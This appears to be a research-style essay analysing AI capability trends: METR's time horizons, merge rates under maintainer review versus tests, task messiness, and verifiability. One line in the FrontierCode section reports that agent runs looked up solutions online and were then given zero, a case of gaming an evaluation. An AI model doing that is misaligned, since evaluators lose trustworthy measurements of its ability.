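If both horizons doubled at the same rate, the ratio would stay constant. It triples from the first model to the last, which suggests slower progress under maintainer review, but most of that increase comes between the first two models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio rises only from 5.2 to 6.3, with a much higher value for GPT-5 in between. This pattern would also fit the jump hypothesis, in which test-passing made a one-off gain around the end of 2024 and progress was roughly equal afterwards. However, only one model predates the jump, and because the horizons are rounded to whole minutes, its ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.

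A straight line through all five models gives a doubling time of roughly 4 months by tests and 14 months by maintainers. Without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the doubling time by tests rises to about 11 months and the maintainers' horizons show no upward trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely determines both rates because it is much older than the other models.

METR reports that the doubling time when tests grade the work could be anything from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer than when maintainers do. The range is so wide partly because doubling time is the inverse of a rate, so if progress as graded by maintainers could be close to zero, its doubling time could be almost infinite. Comparing doublings per year would avoid this problem, but the underlying data would still be weak. Most problems in the benchmark take a similar length of time, so METR had to extrapolate to estimate the task length at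 which success would fall or rise to 50%.

We can use the table to estimate roughly how far maintainer-approved work lags behind work that passes tests. If the horizon by tests grew steadily between the first two models, it passed 8 minutes around September 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 8 minutes by the maintainers' standard in September 2025, about a year later. The normalised pass rates also give a delay of about a year. To see whether the delay is growing, we would need the same estimate for earlier models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon by the maintainers' standard was 2 minutes, but we can't estimate when the horizon by tests passed 2 minutes without test results for models before it.

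### Were merge rates flat in 2025?

Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same graph. It argues that merge rates may have stepped up towards the end of 2024 but show no improvement after early 2025. The post compares three descriptions of the data: METR's gentle upward slope, a step followed by a flat line, and a single constant for the whole period.

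The comparison uses leave-one-out cross-validation. For each of the five models in turn, the analyst fits the description to the other four and predicts the missing merge rate. The score is the average squared error, so lower is better:

| Description of merge rates | Average squared error | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Upward slope | 0.0129 | 11.4 |
| Step, then flat | 0.0117 | 10.8 |
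| Constant throughout | 0.0100 | 10.0 |

On the strength of these scores, Entropic Thoughts concludes that language models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year".

The scores don't justify such a strong claim, because the three typical errors differ by little more than a point and are based on only five observations. The constant has a smaller typical error than the step, so taking the ranking literally would also mean rejecting the improvement in late 2024.

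These release dates also put a sloped line at a particular disadvantage in cross-validation. Predicting Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the other four models means extending the line eight months back from releases that all fall within seven months of one another. Small errors in those four scores therefore cause a large error in the line's prediction, but they barely affect a constant's. Even if merge rates really rose in a straight line and the only noise came from testing each model on 95 problems, a constant would score better on average whenever the true rise was less than about 12 normalised points a year. Differences between individual models would raise that threshold.

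The trend also depends on which models are included. The sample mixes flagship models, such as Opus 4 and GPT-5, with cheaper Sonnet models, so successive points don't track the best available AI. GPT-5's weakness on code quality lowers the later part of the trend. Without GPT-5, METR's figures imply that normalised merge rates rose by about 24.5 points a year instead of 18.5.

Test scores rose more slowly during 2025, so even if merge rates were flat that year, that wouldn't show that hard-to-verify work had fallen behind. Of the 95 problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51, Opus 4 on 60, GPT-5 on 61 and Sonnet 4.5 on 63. The increase from Opus 4 in May to Sonnet 4.5 in September was three problems. A slowdown under both graders looks more like a pause in these models' progress on this benchmark than a difference in rate between test-graded and maintainer-graded work.

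The flat stretch in the data also lasts only seven months, from February to September 2025. It becomes "over a year" only if nothing changed after Sonnet 4.5. Entropic Thoughts acknowledges reports that newer Anthropic and Google models brought another step in ability. It replies that people made similar claims throughout 2025 and that nobody had since measured merge rates as carefully as METR. This is a fair reason to doubt the reports, but it doesn't show that merge rates stayed flat after September 2025, because those months are unmeasured.

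### Evidence from newer models

Later work covers newer models, though with different graders. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, cited METR's result as one reason for creating a benchmark that tests whether code is good enough to merge. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and the criteria for grading them (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Tests, automatic checks and AI reviewers then apply those criteria, so the maintainers don't review each patch themselves. A patch scores zero if it has any "blocker", a fault that would stop a maintainer from merging it.

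One task shows what such criteria can detect. The model had to add a function that prints warnings and use it throughout the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of multi-line warnings but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see no difference, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass. But if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings, each multi-line warning would be split between two places.

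In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. By October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on a revised version, 1.1. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* uses that version's score on the 100 hardest tasks. If Cognition's list does the same, the best score rose by 20 points in under five months. The revision also began giving zero to runs that looked up solutions online, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, a rise of that size makes it unlikely that AI is stuck at its 2025 merge rates.

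Latent.Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026), a newsletter whose author was involved in the benchmark, describes a "huge acceleration" in the results going into December 2025. It gives no figures, but it covers the period that Entropic Thoughts called unmeasured. Neither source shows whether progress in merge quality accelerated as much as progress in passing tests, because that comparison requires both scores for the same patches.

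The newest version of FrontierCode also shows how much the standard can affect apparent progress. Version 2.0 has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Opus 5.5 scores 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3 falls from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between the two models is therefore 0.4 log-odds units on version 1.1 and 1.4 on version 2.0. If they were successive releases, progress would look more than three times as fast on version 2.0. An analyst comparing that trend with test-based scores would first need to correct for the larger gap that version 2.0 produces between the same models.

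*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) provides another set of 100 tasks, with blockers that represent what a maintainer would refuse to merge. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The benchmark awards partial credit, which should make future progress easier to see than a bare merge decision would. So far it has been run only once, on tasks chosen to be difficult for current models, so the results show the models' level but not how quickly they are improving.

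The closest academic study, *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026), compares older and newer models on the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, but without human reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 44% of the problems and the older Claude Sonnet 4 solved 36%, while DeepSeek's newer model solved 44% and its older one 26%. The study also used CodeQL and CodeScene, two programs that look for faults in code, to compare patches for problems that both the older and newer model had solved. Neither program found a consistent improvement.

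This is weak evidence that quality has stood still. For 66 of the 71 problems that both Claude models solved, CodeQL found no difference between the patches. Even if the other five had all favoured the newer model, the result would not have been statistically significant. The comparison also excludes the harder problems that only the newer models solved.

CodeQL may not be a good substitute for a maintainer either. Maintainers had merged all of the original human patches, but CodeQL classified about half of them as making the code worse, compared with 5% to 15% of the AI patches.

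## Time horizons on nine benchmarks

The pull-request study compared two ways of grading one kind of work, while METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares many kinds, from programming and mathematics to computer use and driving. It converts scores on nine existing benchmarks into time horizons, so levels and rates of improvement are in the same units across domains.

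### From pass rates to minutes

To estimate a model's time horizon, evaluators need tasks of very different lengths, a human working time for each task, and a record of the model's successes and failures. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of the human time:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The discrimination $\beta$ is how much the model's log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. It averages about 0.6 on METR's own tasks. At that value, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 12 minutes.

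The time-horizon model is an item response model that uses the logarithm of the time a task takes humans as its difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as ability. Because human time sets the scale, a domain's level is its horizon in minutes, and its rate is the number of times that horizon doubles per year.

In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein gives examples of the range. Picking the file most likely to contain a password takes a person a few seconds, and GPT-2 could do it in 2019. Writing a short script to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network with scrambled internal representations of words takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

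METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The professionals know less about a task's background than someone who does similar work every day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raises the problem that the time a task takes people doesn't reflect the expertise it requires. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for someone who knows how. Rein replies that METR wants to leave expertise out. Models already answer questions that few people can answer, yet fail at ordinary errands, and the number of steps in a task may capture that weakness better than the expertise it requires.

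A time horizon measures how long a task takes someone who already has the skill, and leaves out the time spent learning it. This matters for work that depends on judgement. A good scientist might choose a research direction in an afternoon, but learning to choose well might have taken ten years.

### One gap in level and one in rate

In software, mathematics contests and science questions, METR found time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every 2 to 6 months. Its own software and research tasks were in the middle of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months.

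Visual computer use, in which a model operates a desktop or a website, had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. They were growing at a similar rate, so this looks like a gap in level. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, shows a gap in rate. Its horizon doubled only about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months, while horizons in the other domains doubled two to six times a year. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

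METR puts computer use "~2 years behind" the leading group. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take about 23 months at four months each. A 40-fold gap gives 21 months and a 100-fold gap gives 27. The doubling time affects the lag more, since a 50-fold gap is a lag of 11 months at two months per doubling and almost three years at six.

METR's older measurements provide a rough check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a software horizon of 56 minutes, so a computer-use horizon one-fiftieth as long would be about one minute. GPT-4 had reached about five minutes on software in March 2023. Software therefore passed one minute more than two years before computer use reached it. The delay is longer than 23 months because software horizons doubled more slowly before 2024.

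If the time horizon for computer use kept doubling every four months, it would reach software's early-2025 level around February 2027. If it doubled every five months, it would reach that level in about July 2027, and its lag behind software would grow by three months each year. Both doubling times are within the range METR describes as similar, so the study can't rule out a modest difference in rate.

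Equal numbers of doublings may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's software tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Software horizons crossed this easy range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If computer use has a similar range, its horizon could rise quickly for a while even if the models' underlying ability improved no faster than before.

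### When only the total score is known

Fitting $\beta$ requires results for individual tasks, or at least for easy, medium and hard groups. Many leaderboards publish only an overall percentage. For those leaderboards, METR assumed a $\beta$ of 0.6, as on its own tasks, and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score.

A simplified example shows what can go wrong. If every task takes a person the same time $m$, and a model's overall score has log-odds $L$, then

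$$\log_2 h = \log_2 m + \frac{L}{\beta}$$

Suppose that models go from 50% to 80% on 20-minute problems. With an assumed $\beta$ of 0.6, the estimated horizon rises from 20 minutes to 99, or 2.3 doublings. If the true $\beta$ is 1.2, the horizon rises only to 45 minutes, or 1.2 doublings, so the estimated rate of improvement is about twice the true rate.

METR saw this error on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems where it could use both methods. The true $\beta$ was much higher than 0.6, so the shortcut gave horizons that were too long at high scores and made progress look faster than it was.

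OSWorld, the main benchmark for visual computer use, had only overall scores, so its estimated rate of improvement depends on the same assumption about $\beta$. If its true $\beta$ were 1.2, a doubling time estimated at four months would actually be about eight. Computer use would then be improving half as fast as software, and it would no longer be the study's clearest example of a gap in level but not in rate. METR lists task-level results for OSWorld among the data it would most like to have.

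### Where the human times come from

METR timed people on most of its own tasks, but for the other benchmarks it often had to improvise:

| Data | Source of the human times |
|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | Timed attempts, with estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Average of two experts' time estimates |
| MATH (contest problems) | 28 attempts by METR's Thomas Kwa, 24 of them correct |
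| Mock AIME (contest problems) | An assumed division of a 180-minute exam among its 15 questions |
| LiveCodeBench | Kwa's approximate times from practising for job interviews: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems |
| OSWorld | Length of human demonstrations, divided by people's 72% success rate |
| Tesla FSD | Distance driven, at an assumed 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |

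Dividing OSWorld's times by 0.72 lengthens all its horizons by 38%, which is small compared with a factor of 50 and doesn't change the rate of improvement.

Errors in the spread of the times do affect the rate. Kwa estimates, using a rule of thumb, that a hard LiveCodeBench problem takes five times as long as an easy one. METR calculates that the ratio would have to be about 40 for the benchmark to have the same $\beta$ as METR's own tasks. With that ratio, the time horizon of a model that progressed from easy problems to hard ones would have doubled 5.3 times instead of 2.3. METR thinks a ratio of 40 is unlikely.

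The choice of models can also distort the rate. METR's trend lines include only models that set a new record, and LiveCodeBench's data start with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model. The larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have scored much higher, so the trend may start too low and overstate the rate of improvement.

### When longer isn't harder

METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if $\beta$ was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. A $\beta$ below 0.25 means that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%.

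Video-MME, which asks questions about videos, failed this test. METR used each video's length as its human time. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is meaningless for a model that got a third of the questions about the longer videos wrong.

Long videos might be no harder than short ones because most of the footage is irrelevant to the question. METR tested this explanation on CG-Bench, a similar benchmark that marks the relevant segments. It ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions, and each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

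Price was no better as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive jobs. Anyone who wants to estimate a time horizon for research planning or essay writing would first have to show that longer tasks of that kind are harder for AI.

### Is the driving gap comparable?

For driving, METR treated an hour in which the driver didn't have to take over as success on an hour-long task. The data came from a website that collects reports from Tesla owners. If the system fails at a constant rate, with an average of $k$ minutes between failures, the chance of driving $t$ minutes without a failure is $e^{-t/k}$, which falls to 50% at $t = k \ln 2$. An average of 60 minutes between failures therefore gives a horizon of about 42 minutes.

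The driving horizon measures something different from a software horizon. In later guidance, METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour math problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems are independent. By the same reasoning, much of a ten-hour drive is a one-hour drive done ten times. The horizon's slow growth shows that Tesla's system was slow to become more reliable, but it doesn't show that AI was slow to master longer and more complicated driving tasks.

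Tesla owners may also use the system mainly where they expect it to work. METR adds that Waymo was probably far ahead, so Tesla's trend may not represent the best self-driving technology.

### Domains are not the same as verifiability

A computer can grade nearly all of these benchmarks, so the study mostly compares domains rather than verifiable and hard-to-verify work. Its largest level gap was between two kinds of task that are both easy to check automatically. OSWorld's developers traced more than 75% of the failures they sampled to inaccurate mouse clicks. If a model plans correctly but misses the button, the problem lies in its tools or visual perception, and easier grading wouldn't fix it.

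Doubling times in the machine-graded domains also ranged from two months to six. If time horizons in a judgement-heavy domain doubled every six months, that would be slower than on METR's software tasks, but verifiable domains differ from one another by as much. To attribute slower growth to verifiability, we would need several hard-to-verify domains that were slower on average than several verifiable ones.

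METR suspects that its sample leans towards fast progress. Benchmark developers may choose domains where models are about to improve, and tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly absent from the sample. METR expects real work to be harder than benchmarks but doesn't know "whether it's a constant-factor or rate difference", that is, whether AI starts lower on real work or improves more slowly.

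### METR's own series since 2025

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of software tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so progress looked about a quarter faster. The models were mostly the same, and METR attributes the change in their horizons mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. A similar difference in doubling time between coding and another domain could therefore come from the choice of tasks.

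The newest models soon reached the end of the scale:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4 |
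| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

The first four estimates predate a March 2026 correction to the method that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues presented a new set of tasks in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now manage tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

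This is faster than some well-informed forecasters expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

### How far to trust a horizon of many hours

Estimates of long time horizons depend on very few measurements of how long people take. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set, and most of the human times in the November set are estimates too.

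METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that about 80% of estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. Opus 4.6's horizon also falls from 12 hours to about 7 if METR leaves out publicly available tasks.

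The horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon, counting every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results had improved. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

These errors affect the long-run rate much less. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 89 days since 2024, horizons double about eight times in two years. Cutting only the latest horizon by 30% removes half a doubling from that total. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.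 An untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and the measured rate too slow.

Comparisons between models on the same tasks are also more reliable than the wide intervals suggest. A reply to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which all the models share. This doesn't apply to comparisons between domains, because each domain has its own tasks and errors.

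### Real research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' work give a first indication of whether real tasks lag by a constant factor or improve more slowly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often agents finished tasks without human help in March and October. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations from the time-horizon formula, using the geometric middle of each range of task lengths:

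| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months. If $\beta$ is held at 0.6 in both months, the doubling time is 3.6 months, the same as in METR's latest series. On this evidence, the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI is much shorter than on METR's tasks, at about two hours compared with a working week, but it is growing at a similar or slightly lower rate.

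The horizon at 80% success hardly grew, and Naam's claim that real work is falling further behind the projections rests on this measure. The 50% horizon rose much more because success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. But both 80% figures are extrapolated from tasks on which agents succeeded less than half the time, and two ranges of task length are too few to show that the decline really became less steep.

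OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Such a change could affect the figures a great deal, because between August and October agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, but overstate it if researchers learn which jobs agents do well and assign more of those.

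## Tidy and messy software tasks

Driving and programming differ in so many ways that a comparison between them can't isolate the effect of verifiability. METR also made a narrower comparison within software, between neat, self-contained tasks and tasks with vague goals, little feedback or a changing environment. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, call the less tidy tasks "messy". They listed 16 properties that they expected to set real work apart from benchmarks and to make tasks harder for AI:

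| Aspect of the task | Messy properties |
|---|---|
| Origin | Comes from a real problem that nobody has simplified |
| Judging | Scoring is not purely automatic; some scoring rules are unstated; the result must serve an implied purpose as well as the stated criteria; the task provides no way to check an answer along the way |
| Mistakes | A limited resource can run out; the agent can't easily return to the starting state; an irreversible mistake is fairly likely |
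| Environment | Conditions change by themselves; it is hard to tell which effects the agent caused; an opponent exploits weak play; the agent must coordinate in real time |
| Demands | The agent must seek out information, handle a novel constraint, modify itself or its tools, or improve its own general performance |

Two METR contractors and a researcher marked each property as present or absent in about 100 tasks. They left out the very short tasks, which take a person 30 seconds at most. A task's messiness score was the number of properties present. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

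### Lower success, similar progress

Messier tasks also tend to take longer, so comparing success rates alone would partly measure the effect of length. Kwa and colleagues therefore predicted each task's success rate from how long the task takes people, and compared that prediction with the models' observed success rate. Each additional messy property lowered success by about 8.1 percentage points relative to the prediction. The messiness score explained a quarter of the variation that task length did not explain.

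This penalty can be expressed as extra task length. Near a 50% success rate, losing 8.1 percentage points lowers the log-odds of success by 0.33. Doubling a task's length lowers them by about 0.6 on METR's tasks, so one more messy property lowers success about as much as making the task 46% longer (0.55 doublings). The estimate can't be extrapolated linearly to much messier work. A research paper would have 6 to 12 more messy properties than the average task, which would lower predicted success by 47 to 96 points and put many success rates below zero.

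To compare rates of improvement, Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no sign that progress on the messier half was much slower or had levelled off. At that rate, models would reach a given success rate about 11 months later on tasks with two extra messy properties, and this lag would stay constant.

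Whether AI starts lower or improves more slowly makes a large difference to forecasts. Kwa and colleagues start from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and a doubling time of 218 days, which would bring AI to month-long tasks in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years, while halving the rate of improvement instead would add 4.8 years.

However, either half could appear to improve faster on a different scale. If success rose from 30% to 70% in the tidier half and from 10% to 50% in the messier half, the messier half would have gained more in log-odds (2.2 against 1.7), but its failure rate would have fallen by a smaller factor (1.8 against 2.3). The result is therefore good evidence against a large slowdown on messier tasks, but it can't establish that the two rates were equal.

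Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose the properties partly because current models seemed to struggle with them. This probably exaggerates the penalty more for 2025 models than for 2023 models, which would make progress on messy tasks look too slow. The similar trends are a little more convincing because they appeared despite that bias.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same analysis. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result because messier tasks are closer to real work. But this figure measures the level of performance, not its rate of improvement. The longer tasks in that half probably also lowered the figure a lot, since success on the messier tasks under an hour rose by 40 points and so must have reached at least 40%.

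Witkin's point about public solutions is more relevant to the trend. Of 35 groups of related tasks that Witkin could identify in METR's set, 11 had solutions online, and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. Newer models may have memorised some of the answers. This would distort the comparison between the halves only if public solutions were more common in one of them. They might be more common in the messier half, since tasks taken from real problems count as messier. Progress on that half would then look faster than it really was.

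### Messy tasks can be easy to check

Only four of the 16 properties concern how the result is judged. The one closest to being hard to verify is scoring that isn't purely automatic, but METR scored all the tasks automatically, so this property could hardly affect the comparison. Several of the other properties have little to do with verification. In chess, for example, an opponent exploits mistakes and some mistakes are irreversible, but anyone can check who won.

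Few short tasks had high messiness scores, so the 40-point gains also come from the task lengths with the least mess. The analysis supports a lower level but the same rate of improvement for slightly messy, automatically scored software tasks up to May 2025. It is much weaker evidence about work that takes judgement to grade.

A task can be easy for an evaluator to check but hard for the model to check while working. Two of the hardest tasks for models, relative to task length, were "blackbox" and "symbolic regression". In both, the model has to work out a hidden function, and testing each guess takes a lot of resources. METR can score the final answer at once, but the model gets little feedback before then.

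People can also misjudge how making a task messier will affect AI. In one of METR's tasks, the agent has to find a fact in a folder of research papers. METR gave the files and folders meaningless names and stopped telling the agent which report to look in. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, while o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", but the report was called the "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the wrong name, found nothing, and guessed.

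METR ran the two versions about a hundred times in total, and if it divided the runs evenly, the improvement could easily be due to chance. Still, the change more than doubled the human time, with no sign that it made the task harder for the model. A benchmark with many such changes would give models longer time horizons even if they were no more capable.

### The missing tasks

A more basic objection is that the data leave out the messiest tasks. According to the May 2026 proposal for collecting tasks from engineers' everyday jobs, benchmark builders rarely include work that is hard to grade, and long software projects contain more of it. The tasks that remain also tend to give a model a signal it can steadily improve against, and models do best on tasks of that kind.

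Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* makes the same objection, comparing benchmarking to a search under a streetlight. Evaluators want tests they can run quickly, regularly and automatically, so they end up with clean tasks that have a definite endpoint. METR accepts much of this, and its *Time horizon limitations* (2026) lists messiness and poorly defined goals among the limitations of its measurements.

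The missing tasks can even turn a constant penalty into a difference in rate. Suppose that each messy property always costs 0.55 doublings of time horizon, for old and new models alike. Suppose also that real tasks gain one messy property every time their length doubles, while benchmark tasks stay equally tidy. For the horizon on real work, $r$, to double, models must overcome both the extra length and the extra mess, so the benchmark horizon $h$ has to grow by 1.55 doublings:

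$$\log_2 r = \frac{\log_2 h - \text{constant}}{1.55}$$

If the benchmark horizon doubles every four months, the horizon on real work doubles every 6.2 months. If real tasks gain a messy property only once every four doublings of length, the real-work horizon doubles about every 4.5 months. The gap between the two horizons could therefore keep widening even though models improve equally fast on tidy and messy tasks of the same length. METR's comparison of the two halves couldn't detect this, because the gap depends on how messy long projects are in practice.

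### Turning finished work into tests

The proposed remedy is to create test tasks as a by-product of engineers' normal work:

1. Before starting a job, the engineer saves a copy of the code and writes down roughly what they want to achieve.
2. The engineer does the job and saves the solution.
3. An AI model expands the rough description into instructions that an agent can follow, and drafts criteria for grading the result. A person checks the criteria.
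4. An agent attempts the task from the saved starting point.
5. An AI judge applies the criteria, or the engineer grades the attempt.

Grading usually takes a long time because the grader first has to understand the problem. An engineer who has just solved the problem can quickly judge whether the agent's work could have replaced their own. Clear failures take little time to grade, so most of the effort goes into borderline attempts.

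The method would also suit a study of trends, since evaluators could give each new model the same saved starting point. But the AI writes the detailed instructions after the engineer has finished, when many of the open questions have answers. If the instructions include those answers, the agent no longer has to work out what the vague request meant, and the test loses some of the messiness it was meant to capture. The engineer also judges the code immediately, which is too soon to tell whether it will be hard to maintain a year later.

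Under the proposal, strategy documents and exploratory research would remain difficult to grade, but the skills they require could be tested indirectly, through large projects with a clear final goal. A model that has to reach an ambitious research result must decide what to prioritise and how to spend its resources, even if the result is easy to check. A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because either poor judgement or poor coding could cause it.

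### A twentyfold gap within software

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated how much time horizons differ between kinds of software work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where "SWE" stands for software engineering, Greenblatt compares METR's tasks with two other groups. The last two columns of the table convert the estimates, using the 12-hour horizon METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Greenblatt's figure of one doubling every 3.5 months in 2025:

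| Type of work | Horizon compared with METR's tasks | Horizon in hours | Difference in calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas | About 20 times as long | 240 | 15 months ahead |
| Randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies | 2 to 3 times shorter | 4 to 6 | 3.5 to 5.5 months behind |

Greenblatt previously expected horizons on easily verified tasks to be only about four times as long as METR's, but now considers a factor well over 100 plausible. As of March 2026, Greenblatt estimated the 50% horizon on these tasks at between a month and several years, if the AI could spend about as much as a person would cost. The 90% horizon was much shorter.

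The two gaps also seem to change differently over time. Greenblatt believes horizons on the easily verified tasks are growing faster than exponentially, which suggests a difference in rate. The gap on company tasks did not seem to be growing rapidly, even though Greenblatt thinks models' judgement improves substantially more slowly than their general skill as agents.

### Why checking helps twice

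Greenblatt argues that when a task is easy to verify, developers can train models on it more effectively, and a model can check its own work while doing it. The model can write tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat, so a bad decision rarely ruins the whole project.

A simple calculation shows why self-checking could make horizons grow so fast. Suppose that each step of a project has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, and that the model finds and repairs a share $c$ of its mistakes. It has an even chance of finishing without an unrepaired mistake if the project has about

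$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{0.01\,(1 - c)}$$

steps. This gives the following horizons:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 69 |
| 50% | 139 |
| 90% | 693 |
| 99% | 6,931 |
| 100% | No limit |

If good tests let a model repair 99% of its mistakes instead of 90%, its time horizon becomes ten times as long. On work where it can recognise only half its mistakes, making half as many would double the horizon. The gap in time horizons could therefore widen even if models became equally careful at each step in both kinds of work.

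Greenblatt thinks performance depends more on whether a model can check its own work than on whether its developers can. On this view, performance drops most when the model can't check its work but the developers can still grade it. If the task is hard for the developers to check too, the further drop is much smaller. If so, much of the gap lies within the work that this terminology calls verifiable, and comparing benchmarks with and without automatic scoring would miss it.

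### How strong is the evidence?

Greenblatt's estimates are informed judgements based largely on demonstrations, including personal experiments and a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. In two experiments, AI agents worked on software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. After Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. Greenblatt doesn't identify the projects, and the human times are estimates.

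Another experiment suggests that verification explains only part of the twentyfold gap. On a hard AI research task, the agents made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. The task was also easy and cheap to verify, but it needed good ideas, and Greenblatt reports that the agents were poor at finding them and at choosing which to pursue. The twentyfold estimate applies to tasks that are easy to verify and also need few new ideas, so it can't show how much each property contributes to the gap.

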